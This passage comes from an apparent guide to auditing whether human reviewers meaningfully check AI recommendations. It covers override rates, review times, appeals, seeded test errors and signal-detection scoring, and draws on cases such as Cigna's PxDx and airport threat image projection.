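At the invented agency, the auditor planned for 93 records, and the expert could not redo the review for four of them. In three cases the documents had changed since the review, and in the fourth the reason referred to a phone call that nobody had noted. The failure rate in the sample is 4.3%, but the 95% upper limit, the value of *p* at which four or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%, is about 9.6%. As many as 1,100 of the 11,640 records could have the same problem, so the auditor cannot tell whether the overall failure rate is below the 5% limit.

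Sampling also can't replace the completeness test. A sample drawn from the review log would not have included the 300 cases that the log rejected. Even a random sample of 59 from all 12,000 decisions would have had about a 22% chance of missing them all. A sample of 93 contains fewer than five records per caseworker on average, too few to judge any one caseworker.

### When logging becomes surveillance

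A log of reviews also shows how individual employees work, so managers may be tempted to use it to rank or discipline them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for algorithmic systems and found evidence that some employees resist it. The paper argues that collecting records for accountability can reorganise the work and create new privacy problems.

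Monitoring can also make the records less reliable. According to Brandes's summary of the survey, most respondents who reported a change described it as positive, but some said colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Caseworkers who know managers watch their review times can leave a file open while they do something else.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limits on what an organisation may use logs for, role-based access, retention rules and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. An auditor can follow the same approach by using codes instead of names until a pattern needs explaining, as the 300 missing records did. In a team of 20, colleagues might still guess who "caseworker 7" is, so the agency also needs a written rule on whether managers may use the log in appraisals. Requiring a second person to examine the cases before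 the figures count against anyone would be more reasonable than a total ban, which could prevent a supervisor from helping someone who often rejects sound recommendations.

None of the tests above needs keystrokes, webcam images or continuous screen recordings. If an organisation collects these only to prove that its reviewers are working, the auditor can recommend that it stop. The basic records can also protect reviewers, for example by showing that the screen left out a document.

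## Reading approval, override, timing and appeal data

Routine data can help auditors judge whether reviewers examined the cases, which even a complete set of review records does not show. Most case-management systems log when a reviewer opened a case, which documents they viewed and what they decided, and the appeals office knows which decisions it later reversed. Because these data cover every case, an auditor can find patterns that no single file would reveal.

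Each pattern also has innocent explanations. The figure that organisations quote most readily, the override rate, is one of the hardest to interpret.

### Review time

The benchmark for review times is how long experienced reviewers take when they have no time limit. The team's own average is a poor substitute because the whole team may be rushing.

The best-known figures come from the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") that compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. The system sent claims that did not match to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months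 of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Spending even one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time working year. An auditor needs only staff numbers and case totals for this calculation, so it works even when timestamps are unreliable.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

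A one-second decision can be legitimate if it requires no judgement. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, automatically block claims with the wrong codes, but they do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna denied claims on the grounds that a test or treatment was not medically necessary, and many states require a doctor to review such decisions. One patient, a physician, received such a denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test justified.

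A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for its documents on PxDx in May 2023, and patients sued in California two months later. Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and it argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal district judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

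The court also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients, so those three could not pursue the parts of the lawsuit that concerned PxDx. Cigna said every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and it had no such letters for them. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that other insurers have also denied that an algorithm handled the disputed claims, which patients find hard to disprove. An auditor with access to the routing logs can check whether an algorithm handled a claim, and should do so before drawing conclusions from timing data.

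In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and expected to argue until March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

At the hypothetical benefits agency, the median review took 40 seconds, although the roster allows 3 minutes. If confirming a recommendation takes 10 seconds, caseworkers had 30 seconds or less for the file in at least half of the reviews. Thirty seconds is enough to read about 120 words.

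The median tells the auditor little about how long the slower half of the reviews took. A caseworker could spend 40 seconds on each of 16 simple cases and more than 5 minutes on each of the other 14, and still finish all 30 within the daily 90 minutes. That would be sensible if a single letter settled each simple case. A colleague who spent 40 seconds on every case would have the same median but finish in 20 minutes. The auditor therefore needs the full range of times, and should check whether longer files took longer to review. If a two-page file and a 40-page file take the same time, the reviewer probably isn't reading either in full.

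The logged time may also differ from the time the reviewer spent on the case. Some systems start timing when the decision screen opens, though the reviewer may already have read the documents in another program. Others keep timing while the reviewer takes a break. The auditor can sit with a few reviewers, time them by hand and compare the results with the log.

### Whether reviewers opened the evidence

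Logs of which documents a reviewer opened have an advantage over review times, because the auditor does not have to decide how many seconds are enough. If a caseworker confirmed that someone earns too much to qualify but never opened the payslips, the caseworker probably only read the system's recommendation.

Even so, the caseworker may have seen the payslips on the main screen, or remembered the claim from the month before. Some software also loads every attachment automatically and logs each one as opened, which makes a careless review look thorough. The auditor can check for this by opening a test case without clicking on any document, then seeing whether the log lists any as opened.

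The auditor should examine rejected recommendations in the same way. A caseworker who rejects recommendations without opening the documents may be guessing, and those guesses would count the same as careful corrections in the override rate.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff in Polish job centres overrode just under 1 in 100 of the profiles the algorithm assigned to job seekers. They lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

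The override rate may understate how much the staff influenced the results. Staff entered the job seeker's answers from an interview and had to choose, for example, which of 22 options best described the main obstacle to finding work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff might sometimes adjust a decision to suit the job seeker's expectations. A clerk who disagreed with a profile could in principle have changed an answer instead of overriding the profile, and the statistics would have shown no override. An auditor should therefore look for edited inputs and cases that staff ran more than once.

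Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, but on the ground that parliament should have decided which data it used. The government then chose to abolish it by December 2019.

A 2025 article on the same system, *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on the cognitive limits that lead people to rely too much on automation. It identifies four other kinds of influence on oversight, from policy, the organisation, staff professionalism and the technology. An auditor who finds a low override rate should therefore not assume automation bias is the cause.

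Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers made their own judgements. Both readings are possible, because a 5% override rate is plausible for both good reviewers and very poor ones.

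### Why the override rate cannot settle the question

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors reviewers reject (the detection rate), and what share of its correct outputs they reject (the false alarm rate).

Override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose 600 (5%) of the invented agency's 12,000 monthly recommendations are wrong. Careful caseworkers catch 70% of these and wrongly reject 1% of the 11,400 correct ones. They make 420 + 114 = 534 overrides, a rate of 4.45%.

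Now suppose the caseworkers read nothing and reject 4.45% of recommendations at random. They would also make about 534 overrides, but would catch only about 27 errors.

| | Careful caseworkers | Caseworkers who reject at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 534 | 534 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 420 | 27 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 114 | 507 |
| Wrong recommendations confirmed | 180 | 573 |

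Reviewers who exercise no judgement can produce any override rate. If they reject a fixed share of cases at random, their override rate, detection rate and false alarm rate all equal that share, however often the system is wrong.

The override rate is more useful when the auditor knows the error rate from another source, such as a sample that experts have checked. Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of outputs they overrode. If the agency's override rate were 1%, the caseworkers would have made 120 overrides and missed at least 480 of the 600 errors. In Poland, staff could have corrected every mistake if fewer than 1% of the profiles were wrong, but at most a tenth of the mistakes if 10% were wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly argue that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the reason may be that the model is strong or that the review is ceremonial.

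The median of 40 seconds makes the careless team more likely, because people usually have to read a file to catch 70% of the errors in it. But the detection rate can't be read from the median, because some caseworkers may know which document to check, while others may spend 3 minutes on a file and still miss the mistake. To tell the two teams apart, an auditor can put cases known to be wrong, called seeded errors, in the review queue.

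### Comparing reviewers, months and confidence scores

Auditors can use differences between reviewers to decide where to look first. At an override rate of 4.45%, a caseworker with 600 cases a month would make about 27 overrides. If the agency assigns cases at random, chance alone would usually produce between 17 and 37. In a team of 20, about one person would fall outside that range even if everyone worked equally well. A caseworker with 20 overrides is therefore unremarkable, but chance alone would almost never produce a count as low as 3.

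When caseworkers reject recommendations at different rates, the most likely innocent explanation is that they handle different kinds of cases. If the agency gives complicated claims to its most experienced caseworkers, they would be expected to reject more recommendations. To check this, the auditor can compare caseworkers who handle similar claims or ask the agency to assign cases at random for a month.

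A falling override rate can mean that reviewers have grown complacent after months without a visible error, or that the provider has corrected a fault that used to cause many of the overrides. The auditor can plot the rate over time and mark the dates of software updates, staff changes and new targets. A sudden fall on the day of an update suggests that the system improved, or that the update made overriding harder. A slow decline between updates more likely reflects complacency, particularly if review times also fell.

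Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and reviewers who exercise judgement should usually override low-confidence outputs more often. Suppose 15% of the invented agency's 2,000 low-confidence recommendations are wrong, and 3% of its 10,000 high-confidence ones. The total is still 600 errors, with 300 in each group. The careful caseworkers would override about 11% of the low-confidence recommendations and 3% of the others, while those who reject at random would override 4.45% of both.

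A flat rate is therefore a bad sign if the score predicts errors. The auditor should first check whether it does, because some scores are nearly meaningless and good reviewers would be right to ignore them.

If reviewers can see the confidence score on their screen, a higher rejection rate for low-confidence recommendations cannot show that they also read the file. Caseworkers could look only at the score, reject 11% of the low-confidence recommendations and 3% of the others at random, and produce the same figures as the careful team. They would catch about 43 of the 600 errors.

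### Second signatures

Some organisations require a second person to approve each important decision. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person checks the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which both assess the case without knowing what the other decided.

In a sequential review, a second signature six seconds after the first strongly suggests that the second reviewer signed without checking, because nobody can check a benefits file in six seconds. In a parallel review, it may mean only that both reviewers finished at the same time. The auditor should find out when the second reviewer opened the file. Someone who studied it for five minutes before the first signature may have done the work properly, but the organisation should not then describe the review as a check on the first reviewer's reasoning.

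Second reviewers may also read files throughout the day and sign them all at the end. The log would then show dozens of signatures within a minute, but it should also show that the reviewers opened the files earlier, at different times.

Auditors can also count how often second reviewers disagree with first reviewers. If first reviewers' override rates range from 1% to 8% on similar cases, they are applying different standards, and a second reviewer who really examined their decisions should sometimes disagree. A thousand second signatures without one disagreement would suggest that the second reviewer follows the first. Before concluding this, the auditor should check whether the two settle disagreements in conversation and record only the agreed result.

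### Decisions reversed on appeal

A reversal on appeal is usually better evidence of a mistake than an override, because somebody has examined the case again. But the share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions, since few people appeal and those who do are not typical.

US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Former employees said many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal.

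People in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five of the company's refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a House committee letter quoted by ProPublica. If the appeal decisions were correct, at least 16% of all refusals were wrong and at least 4% were right. Nobody appealed the other 80% of refusals, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere between 16% and 96%.

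The committee's chair suggested that PxDx denials might show similar rates. That is a good reason to ask for the PxDx appeal data, but it is weak evidence about the denials, because they concerned payment for tests and treatments that patients had already received.

The share of appeals that succeed and the share of all decisions reversed on appeal can both be far from the true error rate, as the invented agency shows. The careful caseworkers confirm 180 wrong recommendations and 11,286 correct ones, so about 1.6% of the stopped payments are mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the wrongly treated claimants appeal and win, and that 1% of the others appeal and lose. The agency receives 131 appeals and reverses 18 decisions, or about 14%, nearly nine times the true error rate. If the auditor instead divides the 18 reversals by all 11,466 stopped payments, the result is 0.16%, a tenth of the true rate.

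An auditor could not reliably identify the careless team from the number of reversals either. Caseworkers who reject recommendations at random leave 573 wrong ones in place. If only 3% of those claimants appealed, perhaps because the decision letters did not explain how to, the agency would reverse about 17 decisions, one fewer than for the careful team. An auditor who sees few appeals should therefore read the letters and try to file an appeal before treating the low number as a good sign.

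Appeals also reveal only errors that hurt the claimant. When a caseworker rejects a correct recommendation to stop a payment, the payment continues and the claimant has no reason to appeal.

A high reversal rate may reflect new evidence that claimants sent with their appeals rather than poor review by caseworkers. To find cases where the caseworker missed evidence, the auditor can read a sample of reversals and check whether the decisive document was already in the file when the caseworker confirmed the recommendation.

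A low reversal rate may mean only that appeals staff repeat the original reasoning. When the patient with the vitamin D deficiency first appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he had needed the test to discover one. He won only when the case went to an external reviewer, seven months after the test. Auditors should report internal and external appeals separately. They should also group reversals by the date of the original decision, since this month's reversals may concern decisions from last year.

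To estimate the error rate, the auditor has to include people who did not appeal. A re-performance test can do this if the sample comes from all decisions and the expert does not know which ones led to an appeal.

### When the override rate becomes a target

Caseworkers can meet a minimum override rate without reviewing cases more carefully. Suppose managers at the invented agency worried about careless approval and set the minimum at 5%, to match the system's error rate. Caseworkers who reject at random could meet it by making 600 overrides instead of 534. They would catch about 30 errors instead of 27 and reject 63 more correct recommendations. The agency's figures would look perfect, with 600 overrides for 600 errors, but about 570 claimants would still lose payments by mistake.

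The careful caseworkers have already rejected every recommendation they believed was wrong, so they could meet the target only by rejecting some they believed were right. A maximum rejection rate, by contrast, forces reviewers to accept some outputs they believe are wrong.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. Review times have the same weakness. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The scorecards do not prove that the company rewarded speed, but doctors could see from them that it was tracking speed. A minimum review time would not necessarily help, because reviewers can wait until it has passed before they click.

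An organisation can use override rates to decide which reviewers' cases a colleague should re-examine, but the rates themselves should not count towards pay or appraisals.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest monitoring the quality of overrides, which is much more informative than their number. An expert who checked all 534 overrides at the invented agency would find 79% of the careful team's justified and about 5% of the other team's. Even a sample of 50 would almost certainly be enough to distinguish the two teams.

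This measure can also be gamed. A caseworker who rejected only the ten most obvious errors in a month would score perfectly but might have missed dozens of others. This is another reason to check confirmed recommendations as well as overrides. If about 5% of a random sample of confirmed recommendations are wrong, the same as the system's own error rate, the reviews have done almost nothing to reduce its mistakes.

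## Testing reviewers with errors known in advance

An auditor can plant errors in the reviewers' queue and measure what share the reviewers catch. Unlike the override rate, this share doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong, because the auditor already knows the right answer for each planted error.

### Checklists and experiments

Planting known errors to test reviewers is a small experiment, but most audits rely on checklists instead. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. With a checklist, the auditor turns the legal text into items to tick, such as whether overseers know that people tend to trust AI too much, have had adequate training and have a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while somebody records whether they notice bad outputs and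 override them correctly.

Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already use them for product safety. In May, the EDPS (2026) published one for human intervention in automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers documented governance, trained users, escalation procedures, logs, appeals and the authority to override. But an organisation can tick every item and still have oversight that catches no errors. A checklist is also never complete, because someone could always add another item on reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts.

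Experiments measure whether oversight works, but designing and interpreting them takes expertise. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled when to repeat an experiment, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies may be unable to afford these experiments.

Langer and colleagues propose starting with a checklist, then running an experiment if the result is not clear enough. Their position paper has no data, but the order makes sense. A checklist can show in minutes that reviewers have no way to reject an output, and there is no point in planting errors until the organisation has fixed that.

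Useless oversight can still clearly pass a checklist. The caseworkers at the invented benefits agency have taken a course on automation bias, know the system's documented limits and can reject any recommendation. The agency also has a switch that stops the system, so it would pass all three example items above. Where errors could do serious harm, auditors should therefore run the experiment even after a clear pass, not only when the checklist result is unclear.

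### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners. Threat image projection inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into some of the images of passengers' real bags, typically 1% to 4%. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

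The technique also trains screeners. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would never see one at work, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who detected more of the projected images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of finding the item rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their score.

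This is good evidence that planted cases can predict how people perform on real ones. However, screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected images, so a screener who scores 90% on projected images will probably miss more than 10% of real threats. Reading a benefits file is also a very different task from glancing at an X-ray, so the relationship may not be as strong there.

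The airport's test became less informative over time. Telling stronger screeners from weaker ones with moderate reliability took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Average scores had risen, which left less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images, but the data don't show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

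A testing programme can also lapse without anyone noticing. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that some US airports had switched off threat image projection for long periods because it did not work with the software on new X-ray machines. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had no process for checking whether airports had reported. GAO (2016) now lists its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented. If an organisation says it already seeds errors, the auditor should ask for the results from every office for every month.

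### Building and running the test

Regulators have started to suggest similar tests for AI. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful. The test is optional, and the guidance doesn't explain how to run it.

The planted errors should resemble the ones that the system really makes. An auditor can find these in successful appeals, incident records and overrides that an expert has confirmed. For the invented agency, the auditor prepared 100 wrong recommendations to stop a payment:

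- 40 counted the claimant's wages twice, as in the payroll incident;
- 35 overlooked a document in the file;
- 15 used another person's records;
- 10 relied on a fact that the agency's rules exclude, such as the claimant's country of birth.

The last ten are unfair, and a caseworker can see this in a single file because the screen shows the system's reasons. Other kinds of unfairness are visible only across many cases, as the system might treat late paperwork more harshly when the claimant has a foreign name. To test for this, the auditor can build pairs of files that differ only in the name, make the system's recommendation harsher for the foreign name, and see whether reviewers correct the bias or pass it on. The auditor needs to score these pairs separately, since each recommendation may look reasonable by itself.

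Closed files make realistic test cases with known outcomes, but the auditor has to change the names and dates to protect the people in them. Fictitious files avoid that problem but take longer to write. In both cases, two experts working separately should agree that the recommendation is wrong and that a reviewer could tell from the information on the screen. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, not only on the overseer's ability. If reviewers miss an error that nobody could have detected, the problem is with the information they were shown.

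The auditor also needs planted cases in which the system is right. The invented agency's auditor built 200 of these in the same way as the errors, to measure false alarms and check whether caseworkers can recognise planted files. If caseworkers reject these 200 much more often than ordinary correct recommendations, they have probably noticed something odd about the planted files.

No test case may affect a real person. At the invented agency, each planted case carries a hidden marker that makes the payment system ignore the caseworker's decision. Before releasing the other cases, the auditor sent one all the way through and checked that it produced no letter and did not enter the official statistics or the data that the supplier uses to retrain the AI system. In a hospital, where a planted case could delay a real patient's care, it is safer to run the test on a copy of the system. An auditor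 who alters the output on a real case must make sure that the reviewer then sees the correct output, as airport screeners look at the bag again.

It is usually best to tell staff that test cases will appear over the coming months and what the organisation will do with the results, but not which cases are tests. Only the auditor, a senior official and the technician who loads the files need to know which ones they are.

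The organisation should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Langer and colleagues warn that otherwise an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. The ICO likewise expects a documented test plan that states the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

A 2025 seminar of oversight researchers, summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. Managers can start by considering the harm from errors that reviewers would miss. At the invented agency, a detection rate of 60% would leave 240 of the month's 600 wrong recommendations in place. The deputy director accepted 60% as the minimum for the first test, with a false alarm rate of no more than 3%. With 100 seeded errors, a team with a true detection rate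 of 70% would catch at least 60 about 99% of the time, while a team with a true rate of 50% would do so only about 3% of the time.

### Scoring detection and false alarms together

Over a month, each of the 20 caseworkers at the hypothetical agency received 600 ordinary cases mixed with 15 test cases, five with planted errors in the recommendation and ten with correct recommendations. Together, they rejected 8 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 9 of the 200 correct ones.

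The detection rate was 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%, which rules out the careful team's rate of 70%. It does not rule out caseworkers who reject 4.45% of cases at random, because they would catch eight or more of the 100 errors about 8% of the time. The written reasons are slight evidence against random rejection, since the caseworker named the planted error in three of the eight cases. In the other five, the reason was unrelated to the error. If the same rate applies to the system's own errors, the team catches about 48 of the 600 each month and confirms the other 552.

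A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a normal score, its position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% scores 0, 84% scores about 1, and 16% scores about −1. If reviewers reject wrong and correct outputs equally often, the two scores cancel out and d′ is 0. The better reviewers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, the higher d′ is.

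| Reviewers | Detection rate (score) | False alarm rate (score) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 70% (0.52) | 1% (−2.33) | 2.85 |
| Caseworkers in the test | 8% (−1.41) | 4.5% (−1.70) | about 0.3 |
| Someone who rejects 90% of everything | 90% (1.28) | 90% (1.28) | 0 |

The caseworkers' estimated d′ is 0.3, but with this number of cases the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. They may therefore be unable to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones under their current working conditions.

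Auditors should report both rates next to d′, because very different teams can have the same d′. A team that caught 90% of errors and rejected 6% of correct recommendations would score 2.84, almost the same as the careful team. At the invented agency, it would catch 540 errors a month instead of 420, but it would also reject 684 correct recommendations instead of 114. The agency has to decide which team it prefers. The formula also assumes that the evidence for wrong and for correct cases is equally spread out. If it isn't, d′ can change only because reviewers become more cautious.

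Airports often cannot calculate d′ because they lack a reliable false alarm rate. The system that Buser and colleagues studied counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained oversized bottles of liquid or laptops that passengers should have taken out, so rejecting them was not a false alarm. An organisation that reviews AI outputs can avoid this problem by planting known correct cases from the start.

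Before blaming the caseworkers for a low score, the auditor should check that the planted cases displayed properly and that nobody dealt with an error another way, such as by asking a supervisor. The auditor can then give the same team new cases with no time limit. If they catch most of the errors, the 3-minute limit is probably the problem. If they still miss them, the training or the screen is more likely to be the cause.

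### Why five cases cannot rank a caseworker

Of the 20 caseworkers at the invented agency, 13 caught none of their five planted errors, six caught one and one caught two. This is almost exactly the split to expect if all 20 had the same 8% chance of catching each error, so it gives a manager little reason to congratulate the caseworker who caught two or retrain the 13 who caught none. The true detection rate of the caseworker who caught two could be anywhere between 5% and 85%.

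A good team's results would be just as uneven. If each of the 20 caseworkers caught 70% of errors on average, about three would still catch two or fewer of their five, and about three would catch all five.

The airport data show how many cases a ranking would need. A score's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough, which is adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. On average over the four years, a reliability of 0.8 took 214 images and 0.9 took 481.

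They also confirmed that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability changes with the number of cases. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five cases are a twentieth of 100, so *k* is 0.05. With *r* at 0.7, the result is about 0.1. If caseworkers differ about as much as screeners do, nine-tenths of the differences between their scores on five cases would be noise. At five seeded errors a month, each caseworker would need 20 months to reach 100, and by then some of them would have changed jobs or improved. The agency should therefore treat the test result as a measure of the team.

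### What experiments on biased AI have found

Larger experiments have tested how people who oversee AI respond to unfair recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and select three candidates. Each participant worked without AI advice, with neutral advice, and with simulated recommendations that showed a moderate or a severe racial bias.

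The researchers needed equally qualified candidates to know what an unbiased choice would look like. They had a language model write eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 people to rate them and kept the four with the most similar ratings. They then added names and club memberships that signalled each candidate's race.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice was neutral. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed the bias under some conditions. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the résumés in the study were equally strong and participants might have resisted the AI more if one candidate had been clearly better.

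Experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS cites, produced a more complicated result. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They trained prediction models on the results, including a "generic" model that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" one that did not. They showed 12 pairs of these people to 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked whom they would hire or lend to. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one.

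Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the model would have earned most of them more money. The advice still changed who was chosen overall. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the generic model.

The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but the model's bias still affected their decisions. An organisation that gave its reviewers the same warning could therefore meet the checklist item on awareness without preventing biased decisions. A high override rate does not rule out bias either, because reviewers who disagree with a system nearly half the time can still be influenced by it.

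Both experiments used simplified tasks with low stakes, and neither measured a detection rate like the invented agency's. The mammogram study described by the EDPS came closer because it compared radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong. The two hiring results, 90% and 55%, are so far apart that an organisation has to test its own reviewers rather than use published figures to predict how they will behave.

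### Objections to planted errors

Staff and managers may object that planted cases are artificial. Airport screeners have made the same complaint, saying they sometimes spotted a projected threat only because it looked fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), with 83 screeners and 600 images from a large airport. About one image in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything around it. Misaligned threats were easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Without any visible flaws, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

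Flaws like these make reviewers look better than they are, so a bad result can't be blamed on them. If the invented agency's test had such flaws, its true detection rate would be below 8%. Artificial files can also be too hard, for example if they lack the history of phone calls that caseworkers normally rely on. The auditor can check how realistic the planted files are by mixing them with real ones and asking a few experienced caseworkers who aren't taking part in the test to tell them apart. If these caseworkers do no better than guessing, the files are realistic enough.

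People may also work more carefully when they know about a test, which raises the score, so secrecy can matter. At US airports, TSA staff ran local covert tests in which volunteers carried prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports and, according to TSA officials, screeners did worse than in the local tests. GAO reports that officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret. Seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding people whom the screeners would not recognise, and some used new recruits or staff from other agencies.

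An auditor can reduce the problem by spreading the planted cases over a month or more and comparing review times. If caseworkers spend 40 seconds on ordinary cases and 2 minutes on planted ones, they have probably spotted the planted ones. For the same reasons, a pass deserves more scepticism than a failure. A team that passes an announced test can catch errors, but may not do so in its everyday work.

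Distrust is a more serious objection, because reviewers who feel tricked may stop reporting real problems. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, so staff have good reason to worry. The organisation can promise to publish only team results and keep them out of appraisals. It has good reason to keep that promise, because five cases per person are too few to score individuals reliably. It can also offer staff feedback in return, since seeded cases have known answers that the auditor can go through with the team afterwards. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

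It is better to wait until the end to tell reviewers which cases were tests than to tell them after each case. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. Caseworkers could make the same mistake if the software told them immediately that a case was not a test.

The hardest objection to answer is that scoring a seeded error requires a right answer, and Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by planting only violations of a rule the organisation has already adopted, like the ban on using a claimant's country of birth. Matched files avoid another part, because people can object to identical claims getting different answers without having a complete theory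 of fairness. But neither method helps with a dispute about the rule itself, such as whether the agency should check claimants with irregular incomes more often because their claims contain more mistakes. Reviewers may disagree about that for good reasons, so an auditor who marked one side wrong would be testing their opinions.

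## Auditing oversight when people cannot review every action

Planted errors test how well reviewers examine the cases they see, but some AI systems take far more actions than any team could review. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He said cuts had left the department without the staff and contract support for it, so AI tools would have to do the work and report back.

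*Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also reports the conditions he set for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. The agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer zone around its internal systems. Staff would then monitor the networks and tools continuously.

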